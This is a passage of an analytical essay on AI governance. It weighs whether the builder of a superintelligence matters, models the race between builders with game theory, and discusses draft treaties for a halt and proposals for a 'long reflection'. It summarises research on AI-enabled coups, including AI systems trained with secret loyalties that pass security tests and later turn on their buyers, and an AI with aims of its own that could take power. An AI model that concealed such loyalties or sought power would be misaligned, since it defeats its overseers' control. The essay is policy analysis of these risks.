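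The other sceptical reply is that people have usually learned to cope with dangerous inventions. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), calls this the best such reply. For example, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. A superintelligence could also help with defence as well as attack. Nielsen answers that learning to cope takes time, and that discoveries could come faster than institutions can respond. That worry seems fair, though the world might have enough time if the most dangerous discoveries were also the hardest to make.

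A builder could also try to stop dangerous abilities from spreading by keeping its system secret and preventing anyone else from making one, but this would require the kind of dominance that leaves it unaccountable. If it shares its system to avoid that, more people get those abilities. Every builder faces this conflict, however good its intentions, which is one of the better arguments that the threshold doesn't depend on who the builder is. A builder could compromise, for example by sharing vaccines but not the system that designed them. This would reduce both dangers, but outsiders would still depend on the builder for whatever it chose to share.

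### What progress on control would change

Better control would make the builder's identity matter more. In the earlier formula, the risk is 1 − (*c* × *u*), where *c* is the chance that control works and *u* is the chance that the people in charge avoid disaster if it does. If *u* were 30% for a reckless builder and 90% for a careful one (both figures are invented), the difference in risk between them would be 0.6 × *c*, which grows as control improves.

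| Chance that control works | Risk with the reckless builder | Risk with the careful builder |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98.5% | 95.5% |
| 50% | 85% | 55% |
| 99% | 70.3% | 10.9% |

The two builders are almost equally dangerous when control hardly ever works, but the reckless builder is more than six times as dangerous as the careful one when control nearly always works. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to accept this, writing in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that disputes over whose values to use would be important to resolve if humanity knew how to aim a superintelligence precisely. So the claim that good and bad builders are equally dangerous could be true today but false in ten years, and a politician who learned it as a slogan might keep repeating it.

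Even then, threshold builder-independence could still hold, because every builder's risk could remain above the acceptable level of 1%. In the last row, even the careful builder's risk is nearly 11%. With control at 99%, the people in charge would have to be certain to avoid disaster for the risk to fall to 1%.

Nielsen thinks that progress on control also has a downside. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI systems on people's ratings of their answers, made ChatGPT polite and useful enough to become hugely popular. That success helped set off a race among companies. In his view, much alignment work therefore brings dangerous capabilities closer, and he suspects that many of the people doing it at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely. He calls this a very strong statement and desperately hopes he is wrong. He may well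 be, because companies might have raced anyway with systems that behaved worse. But if he is right, work that makes a superintelligence easier to steer could also leave less time to prepare for its discoveries.

### Six builders compared

The four reasons don't apply equally to every builder. The table lists what six kinds of builder would bring to the project and what each would still lack.

| Builder | What it brings | What it still lacks |
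|---|---|---|
| A well-meaning company | Skilled engineers and speed | Any public mandate, and a board that could reliably stop its chief |
| An elected government | Legitimacy at home, courts and armed force | Consent from the rest of the world, and checks that would survive the launch |
| A dictator | Armed force, secrecy and quick decisions | Legitimacy, and anyone who can safely correct him |
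| A lone individual | Secrecy and perhaps good intentions | Money, skilled staff and legitimacy |
| A consortium of states | Wider legitimacy, and members who watch one another | Speed, tight security and clear command |
| A builder of perfect goodwill | No wish to abuse its power | Sure control, moral knowledge and a way to prove its goodwill |

The company probably has the best chance of steering the system, because it employs many of the people who know most about how to do it. Its weakness is accountability. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors used their legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The employees had more influence over the outcome than the board did. If AI systems did the employees' work, a chief executive could ignore both the board and the employees.

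Elected governments have a better claim to political power, but they don't always tell voters, or even their own senior officials, what they are building. Bostrom (2025) notes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that only a handful of congressional leaders knew the Manhattan Project existed, and that Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt died. Truman used the bomb within four months. A government might also take over a superintelligence project it had not designed. Forethought expects that if a company got close to AGI, its government would step in, so that the project would change hands in a hurry and without other countries' involvement.

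A dictator does worst on almost every count. He already rules without independent courts or a free press, and he has less reason than most rulers to leave moral questions open. He may even be worse at controlling the superintelligence, since engineers who fear him will be slow to report faults. His one advantage is that he might be able to keep dangerous discoveries secret, but he could also use them himself.

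It would be very hard for a lone individual to build a superintelligence from scratch. Forethought estimates that on current trends the largest training run will cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. An individual is more likely to take over a system that a large organisation has built. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use AI systems they have not released, describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next system. Without proper oversight, they could start using it to gain power for themselves. The company would still officially be the builder, though only four or five people would control the system.

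In a consortium, by contrast, each member has a reason to notice if another tries to take control. The difficulty is deciding whom to include. Forethought cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join an AGI project, the figure was 31%. Including more countries would be fairer, but it might bring in more governments that favor authoritarian rule. However, powerful states that were left out could steal the system or attack the project for fear of what it might become.

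Suppose a builder has perfect goodwill, which removes the risk from bad motives, but still has a 10% chance of losing control, a 10% chance of making a terrible but honest mistake, and a 10% chance of its discoveries reaching someone who misuses them. If these are independent, its chance of avoiding all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, which leaves a 27% risk. To get the total down to 1%, the builder would need more than goodwill, because it would have to reduce each danger to about a third of 1%.

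Probably the most serious challenge to threshold builder-independence is that such a builder would know its limits. It could limit the system to curing diseases, leave every large question open and invite others to inspect its work. That would greatly reduce the chance of an honest mistake but do less about the other two dangers. Outsiders would also have to take the goodwill of the builder and its successors on trust. A builder that cared about everyone and understood these problems might decide not to build.

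### The strongest evidence that the builder matters

In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how a small group could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. They assume that AI systems do what somebody wants and ask who that is. They identify three things that would make a coup easier.

The first is open loyalty to one person. A president or general who replaced soldiers and officials with AI systems could make those systems obey only him, and would no longer need to persuade anyone to join a plot. The second is secret loyalty. The makers of an AI system could train it to serve them while appearing to serve its customers, so that military robots would pass every security test and then turn on the government that bought them. The third is exclusive access. If a few people had the only system with superhuman abilities in hacking, persuasion, strategy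 or weapons design, they could build up power until nobody could stop them.

These opportunities differ by job. A head of state has the authority to choose what the army uses and whom it obeys, so open loyalty is the easiest route. The head of an AI company has no army but is well placed to hide a loyalty in systems that the army will buy. An officer commands real force, but usually has superiors and has to get the technology from others. Senior people in a company see a new system first, and senior people in a government can demand to, so either group could benefit from exclusive access.

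The safeguards differ accordingly. The report recommends that AI developers set and enforce rules against misuse, have their systems audited for secret loyalties, and share their most advanced systems with several independent parties. It recommends that governments set principles for their own use of AI, oversee developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. If three unconnected companies each supplied a third of an army's robots, a plotter at one company would have to defeat the robots supplied by the other two.

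No one has yet carried out a coup of this kind, so the evidence is limited to reasoning about motives and opportunities. But the reasoning is persuasive, and if it is even roughly right, the danger depends at least partly on who the builder is in any world where people can control their AI systems. A company that accepted outside audits and shared its systems would be less dangerous than one whose founder refused audits and kept the systems to himself.

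It is harder to say whether the safeguards could bring any builder below the threshold. If there is a 10% chance that somebody plants a secret loyalty, and audits catch nine in ten such attempts, the remaining risk from this route alone is 1%, which is all the risk the example allows. The safeguards also depend on people who might want to get round them. A company's leaders can weaken its rules, and a president may have appointed the officials who oversee the project.

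A comment in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that someone who attempts a coup with AI has to trust the system to seize power and can't easily use other people to keep watch on it. This would make it much easier for a system with its own aims to take power for itself. If so, an ambitious builder is worse at controlling the system as well as at everything that comes after, and Yudkowsky and Soares are too quick to say that the builder's character doesn't matter while control remains unsolved.

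*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises similar concerns. It rejects the idea that everything depends on alignment, lists takeover by humans as a separate danger, and recommends raising the chance that the politicians and executives with most influence over superintelligence are responsible, competent and accountable. This would be wasted effort if all builders were equally dangerous, but it is worth doing if some are less dangerous than others, even if none is acceptably safe.

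### Designing a better builder

If builders differ, it makes sense to ask which feasible builder would be best. Forethought proposes an international project modelled on Intelsat, the organisation through which many governments built a satellite communications network. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. Members would ban the training of frontier systems outside the project. Non-members that stopped such training would get a share of the benefits and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty.

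The United States would have 52% of the votes, so it could settle most matters alone. Major decisions, such as what values to train into the system and when to deploy it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. If the technology allowed, each founder would also hold an encrypted part of the finished system, and nobody could assemble the parts unless two thirds of the founders agreed.

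The main purpose of these arrangements is to prevent any single country from becoming a dictatorship while it controls a superintelligence. A project with no close rivals could also slow down at dangerous moments, and Forethought thinks that even a few months could be hugely valuable. The arrangements would be temporary, with a permanent settlement due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Forethought prefers this to a project run by the United Nations mainly because it thinks the United States might actually join.

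The proposal is most convincing about the period before the project becomes overwhelmingly powerful. A shutdown switch in Canberra would worry an American president who still needed the data centres, but it would worry him less once the system could design replacements for them or find a way to disable the switch. The proposal is also tentative. It lists bureaucracy, poor decisions and the concentration of power as concerns, and acknowledges that many of its details are likely to be wrong.

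Bostrom would rather leave the work to companies. In his open global investment model, one or more AGI companies would sell shares to people and governments around the world, including America's rivals, and operate under rules set by their host government. He gives three reasons. Property and company law are old and familiar, and may hold up better under strain than a new institution. Wide ownership would give powerful people in many countries something to lose if anyone seized or attacked the company. The model is also close enough to the present arrangement that it could begin immediately.

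He also argues that it would be fairer than a national project. An American government project would exclude about 95.8% of the world's population. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everyone has the same share, to 1, where one person has everything. World share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, while an American project would score about 0.96, even if every American had an equal say in it.

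That is a modest improvement, and shares don't always bring much influence. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, some shares carry one vote and others, which might go to founders, carry a thousand. He concedes that people in poor countries would have very little say, but asks what realistic alternative would give them more. He also intends the model for the period before full superintelligence, after which people may have to rethink government altogether. He accepts that if events move fast, the result will depend more on "the values and competence of the specific individuals" in key positions, which is nearly the opposite of strict builder-independence.

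Forethought and Bostrom disagree mainly about which institutions have a relevant track record. Forethought says that democracies, unlike companies, have a record of governing political power. Bostrom says that company law has a long record, which a new treaty organisation would lack. Both are right about the past, so the choice depends on whether an AGI project would be more like a large firm or a state. If it would start out like a firm and become like a state, neither record is much of a guide.

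Neither proposal claims to bring the risk down to anywhere near 1%. Bostrom says he doesn't hold his model with very high conviction, and he presents the choice as one between imperfect options. Both proposals can therefore rank builders sensibly even if no builder deserves permission. But a better builder may also be a faster one. Forethought wants its project to pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than there would otherwise be, and its author would gladly accept earlier AGI in return for more control over how it arrives. Someone who thinks every builder is too dangerous should refuse that trade, unless a worse builder would otherwise get there first.

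## If someone else will build it anyway

Many of the people building advanced AI agree that it is dangerous but carry on because they expect somebody else to build it if they don't, probably with less care. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. The two helped found OpenAI that December. Amodei and several colleagues later left OpenAI to start Anthropic. Musk started xAI and has indicated that he joined the race because it would go on without him, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

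People who argue this way can accept that no builder is safe. What they reject is the conclusion that careful builders should therefore wait.

### The case for staying ahead

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) makes the case most fully. It calls AI-powered authoritarianism "too terrible to contemplate" and proposes an "entente" of democracies that would secure the supply of chips, build quickly and keep the best hardware from its adversaries. The entente would use AI to gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with any country that supported it, until even hostile governments were better off giving up the contest.

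In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei explained why he doesn't favour stopping the development of powerful AI. If one company held back, he wrote, its competitors would get there "nearly as fast". If every company in the democracies stopped, he expects that authoritarian countries would keep going, and he knows of no way to enforce a halt on them. He would instead deny them chips and let the democracies use the resulting lead to build more carefully. He thinks this could gain a few years at most, because those countries would learn to make their own chips.

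By June Amodei was also asking for government power to block models that fail safety tests. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he accepts that governments may need stricter measures once AI systems are more like nuclear material than aircraft. But he still wants democracies to lead, and compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines.

His company's paper *2028* (Anthropic, 2026) recommends that America and its allies get 12 to 24 months ahead of China. It also concedes that a close race would push companies to release systems without prudent testing and make governments reluctant to regulate them. As evidence that Chinese builders take less care, it reports that in 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results. American government testers also found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of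 openly malicious requests when they used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These differences are real, but refusing malicious requests is very different from staying under control as a superintelligence, and Anthropic competes with the companies it criticises.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which warned that a one-sided halt would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

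### Working the decision

Suppose a careful builder is deciding whether to go ahead. Let *s* be the risk of a very bad and irreversible outcome if it builds. If it abstains, another builder goes ahead with probability *p*, and that builder's risk is *o*. Building then lowers the overall risk only if

*s* < *p* × *o*.

If *s* is 20% and *o* is 40%, the turning point is *p* = 50%. If the rival is 80% likely to build, abstaining carries a 32% risk, so the careful builder should go ahead. At 30%, abstaining carries a 12% risk, so the careful builder should stay out. The race objection can therefore succeed even if both builders' risks are far above any acceptable level.

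A lot depends on how much safer the careful builder is. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, say that neither good nor bad builders could control a superintelligence, which makes *s* and *o* practically equal. If so, building could not lower the risk, even if the rival were certain to go ahead. Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, likewise calls the entente strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to America's security interests.

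Amodei doesn't claim that *s* is small. Scher and colleagues cite his estimate of a 10 to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. This estimate covers AI in general, but he doesn't exempt firms like his own. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him naming AI companies as "the next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments. Builders also have a motive to underestimate their own risk. If a builder puts *s* at 20% when it is really 35%, it will go ahead whenever *p* is above 50%, although it should only go ahead above 87.5%.

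The inequality also assumes that once the careful builder has finished, nobody else will build. Suppose there is still a 25% chance that the careless rival builds a superintelligence afterwards. The risk of going ahead is then

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 28%,

and the turning point rises to *p* = 70%. The careful builder could prevent this only by dominating all its rivals, which would leave it unaccountable.

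*p* also depends on whether the careful builder enters. A new competitor attracts investors, trains engineers who later move elsewhere, and frightens its rivals into spending more. Suppose the careful builder's entry raises *p* from 40% to 60%. Had it stayed out, the risk would have been 16%, which is less than its own 20%. But once it has entered, it calculates that abstaining would carry a 24% risk, because its rival now has a 60% chance of building, and wrongly concludes that it was right to enter.

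Racing also leaves everyone less time for safety work. Suppose *p* is 60%, but without the careful builder's competition the rival would take two more years and reduce its risk from 40% to 30%. Abstaining would then carry an 18% risk, and the careful builder should stay out after all.

The rival can make the same calculation. Imagine two builders, each of which puts its own risk at 20% and the other's at 40%. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first, and for simplicity only the winner's system matters. Either builder would then see the risks like this:

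| | The rival builds | The rival abstains |
|---|---|---|
| It builds | 30% | 20% |
| It abstains | 40% | 0% |

Each should build if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to build, and abstain if it thinks the chance is lower. The threshold is now two-thirds because entering a race doesn't guarantee winning it. If both are sure that the other will build, both will, and both predictions will be correct, but at least one of them is wrong to think it is the safer builder.

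Two builders who cared only about avoiding disaster would both prefer that neither of them build, which gives some hope for an agreement. Real builders also want money, prestige and military power, so they may be tempted to build even when their rival abstains.

All of this treats the decision as the builder's to make. But in *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticises Amodei for insisting on pushing forward, and thinks that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence. Amodei could reply that a careless rival wouldn't ask for consent either. That is a reason to want the rival stopped, but it doesn't give Anthropic anyone's permission.

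### How much safety racers give up

So far *s* has been a fixed number, but competition can change how carefully a builder works. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. The team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds first. If its safety level is 0.7, it has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

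Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team could gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest version no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that gives up a little safety raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ. In return it accepts more risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one case in *n*. The two effects balance when the chance of disaster is

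1 − μ / (*e* × *n*),

or zero if μ is at least *e* × *n*. Adding teams makes things worse because each is less likely to win, and so has less to lose by being reckless.

The table applies their formulas with μ set to 2 and enmity at its maximum of 1. A team that abandons all precautions then gains half as much as it would from the largest possible advantage in capability.

| What the teams know | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
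|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowing where rivals stand makes the race more dangerous here because a leader that sees one close behind will cut its precautions to stay in front. Lowering enmity (*e*) from 1 to 0.5 reduces the risk with five fully informed teams from 67% to 45%.

Adding teams can reduce the danger when skill matters much more than corner-cutting. If each team knows only its own capability, only the weaker teams cut corners, and with many teams the winner is unlikely to be weak. For example, if μ is 5 and *e* is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

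These results weigh against a careful builder joining the race, because its entry usually raises the risk and the competition gives it a reason to become less careful. Armstrong and colleagues think it would help more if teams merged and built trust. But they note that teams keeping their progress secret to avoid provoking one another will also find it harder to reach agreements.

The percentages are useful only for comparing one race with another. A team in the model can avoid all danger by choosing full safety, but if premises 2 to 4 are right, no real builder has that option. Teams in the model also can't decide not to build.

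### When a pause would be in a country's own interest

Roussel and colleagues model two countries that can each race or pause, and they allow a catastrophe to be much worse than losing. A country that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A country that pauses works more slowly but runs no such risk. A country gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival wins safely, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. If either country loses control, both get −*C*.

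Depending on these values, the countries end up in one of four situations:

- *Preemption*: both race, and neither would gain by pausing.
- *Trust*: both will pause if each expects the other to, and both will race if each expects a race.
- *Safe Harmony*: both pause.
- *Subversion*: the leader pauses, and the country behind races to overtake it.

The paper's formulas show how bad a loss of control has to be before the countries stop racing. For two evenly matched countries they give these thresholds:

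| Assumptions | A joint pause holds if *C* is above | Each pauses even if the other races if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (*W* = 1), little doubt about how to build it | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all (*W* = 1), more doubt | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller advantage (*W* = 0.7), little doubt | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, a country that thinks losing control would be five times as bad as winning would be good will keep to a joint pause but won't pause alone. A country that expects extinction would presumably put *C* well above 9, so it would pause whatever its rival did, because it would gain nothing by adding its own chance of destroying everyone. So this model contradicts the claim that countries must race however dangerous they think superintelligence is.

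A large lead has mixed effects. Suppose one country is far enough ahead to have an 88% chance of winning if both follow the same policy, with the other assumptions as in the first row. It will pause whatever the other does once *C* is above about 1.4, but the country behind won't join until *C* is above about 3.6, compared with 1.6 when they are level. In this model, then, a big American lead makes China harder to bring into a pause, though it may improve the prospects for talks with China on safety, as Anthropic argues.

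Roussel and colleagues conclude that competition still dominates and leaves limited room for a moratorium. They think the conditions for one may be closer than people assume, because governments act on how dangerous they believe AI to be, and concern has grown since 2023. Their evidence includes open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the new government institutes that test AI. This shows that more people are worried, but it is weaker evidence that governments fear losing control of AI more than losing the race. Trump's speech to the UN in September 2026 suggests that his government does not.

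The "pause" in the model is also rather generous. A country that pauses can still win, and would do so safely, so the model describes slow, perfectly careful development more than a long halt in which nobody wins. Countries would have to give up more under a real moratorium. The model also leaves out the problem of verifying that the other side has paused. Two of the paper's seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2025 statement calling for a ban, though readers can check the algebra themselves.

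### A draft agreement

Scher and colleagues, who work at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, have drafted a treaty meant to solve the problem of trust. Every member would promise not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone on its territory from doing so. Since nobody knows exactly which system would be the first dangerous one, the draft bans large training runs of any kind. It measures their size in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations a computer performs.

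| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from authorised exceptions such as medical AI |

The upper limit is about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. People could keep using existing AI systems but could do only limited further training on them.

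Inspectors would enforce these limits by tracking chips. Within 120 days, members would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into facilities that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. A data centre with 100,000 chips is hard to hide because of its size and electricity use, but clusters of fewer than a hundred could be very difficult to find, so inspectors would also rely on sales records, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.

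The most controversial part of the agreement is a ban on some research. Scher and colleagues say that better algorithms have been cutting the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need less than 10²² in a little over four years, and no inspector would have to approve it. They accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and would ban only work that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. They guess that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do that work.

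The United States and China would run the agreement through a council on which each has a veto. Other countries could join, and the council could admit more members. Countries outside the agreement would get no AI chips. If one of them tried to build a superintelligence, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project by other means. Scher and colleagues want these powers because they think a halt by the United States alone would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A halt by both countries, with no enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years.

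An agreement like this lowers *p* in the earlier calculation, and it doesn't have to be perfect to help. Suppose only a reckless secret project would break the ban, with an 80% risk of disaster. If there is a 10% chance of such a project, the total risk is 8%, well below the careful builder's 20%. But the chance of evasion adds up over time. At 2% a year, it reaches about 45% over thirty years, which raises the total risk to 36%. Scher and colleagues recognise that leaders might one day have to choose between tolerating the risk of a secret project and leaving the agreement so they can build a superintelligence themselves.

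The draft may also be getting out of date. It was meant to stop AI development before any system could do much of the work of AI research. By June 2026, according to Amodei, AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies. If existing systems can already speed up research substantially, inspectors would have to monitor how people use them as well as how they train new ones. Scher and colleagues say this would be more invasive.

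They admit that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist. Neither the United States nor China signed even the much milder call for controls in September 2026.

### Whether a halt needs the governance that humanity lacks

Stopping superintelligence everywhere would take inspectors in every major country, limits on research, and the power to act against governments that refuse to cooperate. If humanity can build institutions like that and keep them honest, perhaps it can also govern a superintelligence. Otherwise, a global halt looks impossible, or dangerous in its own right. The argument for waiting therefore seems to depend on the same ability to govern that its supporters believe humanity lacks.

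The best reply is that it is easier to stop superintelligence from being built than to direct it. People who want to direct a superintelligence have to decide what it is for, who gives it orders, how they pass on that power and what happens when they disagree. Inspectors enforcing a halt mainly have to find out whether anyone is running a large cluster of chips. Countries can agree to a halt even if they have opposite views on religion, property and human rights.

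Rivals have managed similar things before. Under the START I treaty, which cut their nuclear arsenals, American and Russian inspectors made hundreds of visits to each other's sites in the first few years. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons has 191 members, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built the bomb, and North Korea left and built it too. The world has survived those failures, but Scher and colleagues think a single failure with superintelligence would be too many. Past treaties show that rivals can slow the spread of a technology and check on each other, but not that anyone can keep the number of violators at zero.

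Amodei's claim that no meaningful enforcement mechanism exists seems to conflict with his own plan. He wants to slow China down by denying it chips, and Anthropic expects Huawei to produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If a few companies in friendly countries control a resource that every builder needs, governments have at least one way to enforce a halt. But Anthropic's paper also describes how easily builders can evade controls. American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and Chinese companies reportedly train models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres. A treaty that China cooperated with would close some of these gaps, but China would have little reason to cooperate if America kept all its chips running.

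Hanson's worry that whoever enforces a wait could become a permanent power also applies here. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse the power to monitor computers and track researchers, but they argue that the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. The comparison is fair, since an inspector with a list of chips has much less power than the owner of a superintelligence, and people could still resist a corrupt inspectorate with strikes, lawsuits and elections. But the council would answer to two governments, one of which holds no competitive national elections, and the draft gives everyone else little say over their decisions.

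The vetoes sensibly protect against one country using the treaty to dominate the other, but they could also make the halt hard to adjust. The treaty's technical director could tighten a limit in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it, so either could keep a loophole open by doing nothing. Either could also stop the council from relaxing the limits, even after the other was convinced the danger had passed.

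Stopping is least plausible as an easy alternative to steering when a great power breaks the treaty. Treaty members could cut off a small country's chips or destroy its data centres, but nobody could safely do that to the United States or China, which both have nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky and Soares say that stopping "might not even be all that hard" once world leaders realise the danger. Roussel and colleagues' model helps explain why that could be true, because in it countries that fear a loss of control enough will pause without a higher authority to enforce it. A treaty could reassure governments that already had that fear, but it couldn't do much about a great power that lacked it.

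## Whether understanding would grow during a wait

Premise 5 is that waiting can supply the answers humanity lacks about values and governance. For that to be true, people must be able to learn what they need without building a superintelligence, and they must do the work while the halt lasts. Whoever then decides about a launch must also accept the results, because a good argument changes nothing if nobody reads or accepts it. When England legalised sex between men in 1967, Bentham's essay against punishing it had gone unpublished for about 180 years.

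Nobody knows how long a wait would need to be, and proposals range from six months to a million years.

### The long reflection

Ord and MacAskill's long reflection is the most ambitious proposal. In *The Precipice*, as quoted in Hanson (2021), *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, Ord describes it as the second of three phases. Humanity would first reach what he calls existential security, where the risk of a final catastrophe is low and stays low. It would then use the long reflection to decide what it wants, and finally set out to achieve it.

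*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects passages from two 2018 interviews with MacAskill. In one he imagined ten billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is valuable, and in the other he suggested perhaps a million years. He compared this to a person thinking before choosing a career. If civilisation has a billion years ahead of it, 10,000 years is the same fraction of that time as seven hours is of an eighty-year life.

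During the reflection, people could do anything that looks good on nearly every moral view, such as learning more about the world and becoming better at empathy and cooperation. They would put off settling other stars or rebuilding civilisation around one idea of the good. Ord also lists genetic changes to human biology among the steps that need great care. MacAskill would let AI systems supply arguments, but people would make the moral judgements, at least at first. He thought it would be reckless to tell obedient machines to work out what is right and then do it.

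These interviews leave it unclear whether superintelligence would come before or after the reflection, since MacAskill expected people to have vastly more intelligence at their disposal by then. In the discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord said he had pictured the reflection coming first, and thought MacAskill had too. In his version, people would rely on narrower and safer tools, such as programs that prove theorems, and would ideally have thousands of years. This is the version that supports premise 5, because a reflection that needs a superintelligence can't be a reason to delay building one.

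Dai, whose post started that discussion, doubts that security can come first. He thinks people are flawed enough to lead the process astray in its early stages, or to end it too soon out of overconfidence. Ord would still deal with the urgent dangers before turning to reflection, and expects most traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice them. He is hopeful because humanity made so much moral progress over the past three thousand years, even though very few people were free to think about such questions. Dai also draws hope from this progress, but calls it mysterious. This weakens the case for waiting, because people who don't know what caused past progress can't be sure that a halt would preserve the cause.

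### Enforcing the reflection and ending it

Hanson objects that irreversible change is a normal part of life. Many small choices push in the same direction, and within a few decades they add up to a change that is extremely hard to reverse. Nobody voted to rebuild cities around the car, for example, but rebuilding them again would be extremely expensive. Hanson argues that an authority would need far more control over people to prevent all such changes for centuries than to prevent nuclear war.

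He also expects people to grow used to a static world and come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. If twelve blocs of countries all had to agree that humanity had learned enough, and each independently had a 90% chance of agreeing, the chance of unanimity would be only about 28%. If nine votes were enough, the chance would be about 97%, but a quarter of the blocs might have to accept an irreversible step they had voted against.

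Ord says that Hanson is attacking a straw man, because neither Ord nor MacAskill ever proposed banning all new technology until the reflection was over. They would delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading across the galaxy. This answers much of Hanson's objection, but not all of it. If the delay also stopped parents from choosing their children's genes, enforcing it everywhere would be much more intrusive than inspecting data centres. A halt that covered only superintelligence would leave most of life unaffected, but somebody would still have to decide when to end it.

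Stocker (2020) argues in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that Ord's phases can't happen in order. To remove the danger of nuclear war, humanity might need a world government, or one country with all the nuclear weapons. To reason well enough, people might first enhance their own brains. But the reflection should examine decisions like these before anyone makes them.

Stocker also doubts that the reflection could last. Ten thousand years is about 500 generations, and most of them would give up benefits for descendants they would never meet. Any group that expected a great prize for reaching the galaxy first would have a reason to break the halt, and others who foresaw this would try to break it sooner. Taken literally, this reasoning implies that no treaty could last, yet some survive for decades because members can catch and punish cheats. The argument is much stronger against a very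 long halt than a short one. If there is a 1% chance each century that somebody breaks the halt, it has about a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years but more than a 99% chance of lasting 50.

He also questions whether there is an answer to find. He follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin in thinking that good things can conflict. For example, Athens gave its citizens wide political participation and Sparta imposed military discipline, but no city could have done both. More thought wouldn't remove such conflicts, but it could show people which are real and which they could settle with a trade, and that may be enough to avoid the worst mistakes.

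Stocker's point about Aristotle is harder to answer. Aristotle defended slavery in a society that depended on it, and thinkers in the long reflection might likewise defend whatever kept their society going. The same could happen during a twenty-year wait, because researchers whose salaries came from the moratorium would have a reason to conclude that the world needed more research.

Other critics fear a great stagnation, in which people would become worse at thinking because they no longer had to deal with reality. A general who misjudges the enemy loses battles, and a company that misjudges its customers goes bankrupt, but a moral theory can stay fashionable for a long time even if it is wrong. If the economy also stopped growing, one group could gain only at another's expense, and people would use moral arguments to fight over resources.

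A halt on superintelligence would leave trade, science and ordinary politics running, so this problem is less serious than it would be if reflection froze the economy. MacAskill also wants a variety of societies with fairly free migration between them, so that people can compare ways of life and move. Besides, competition is a poor guide to morality. Atlantic slave traders competed for centuries without learning from it that the trade was wrong.

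### Three shorter waits

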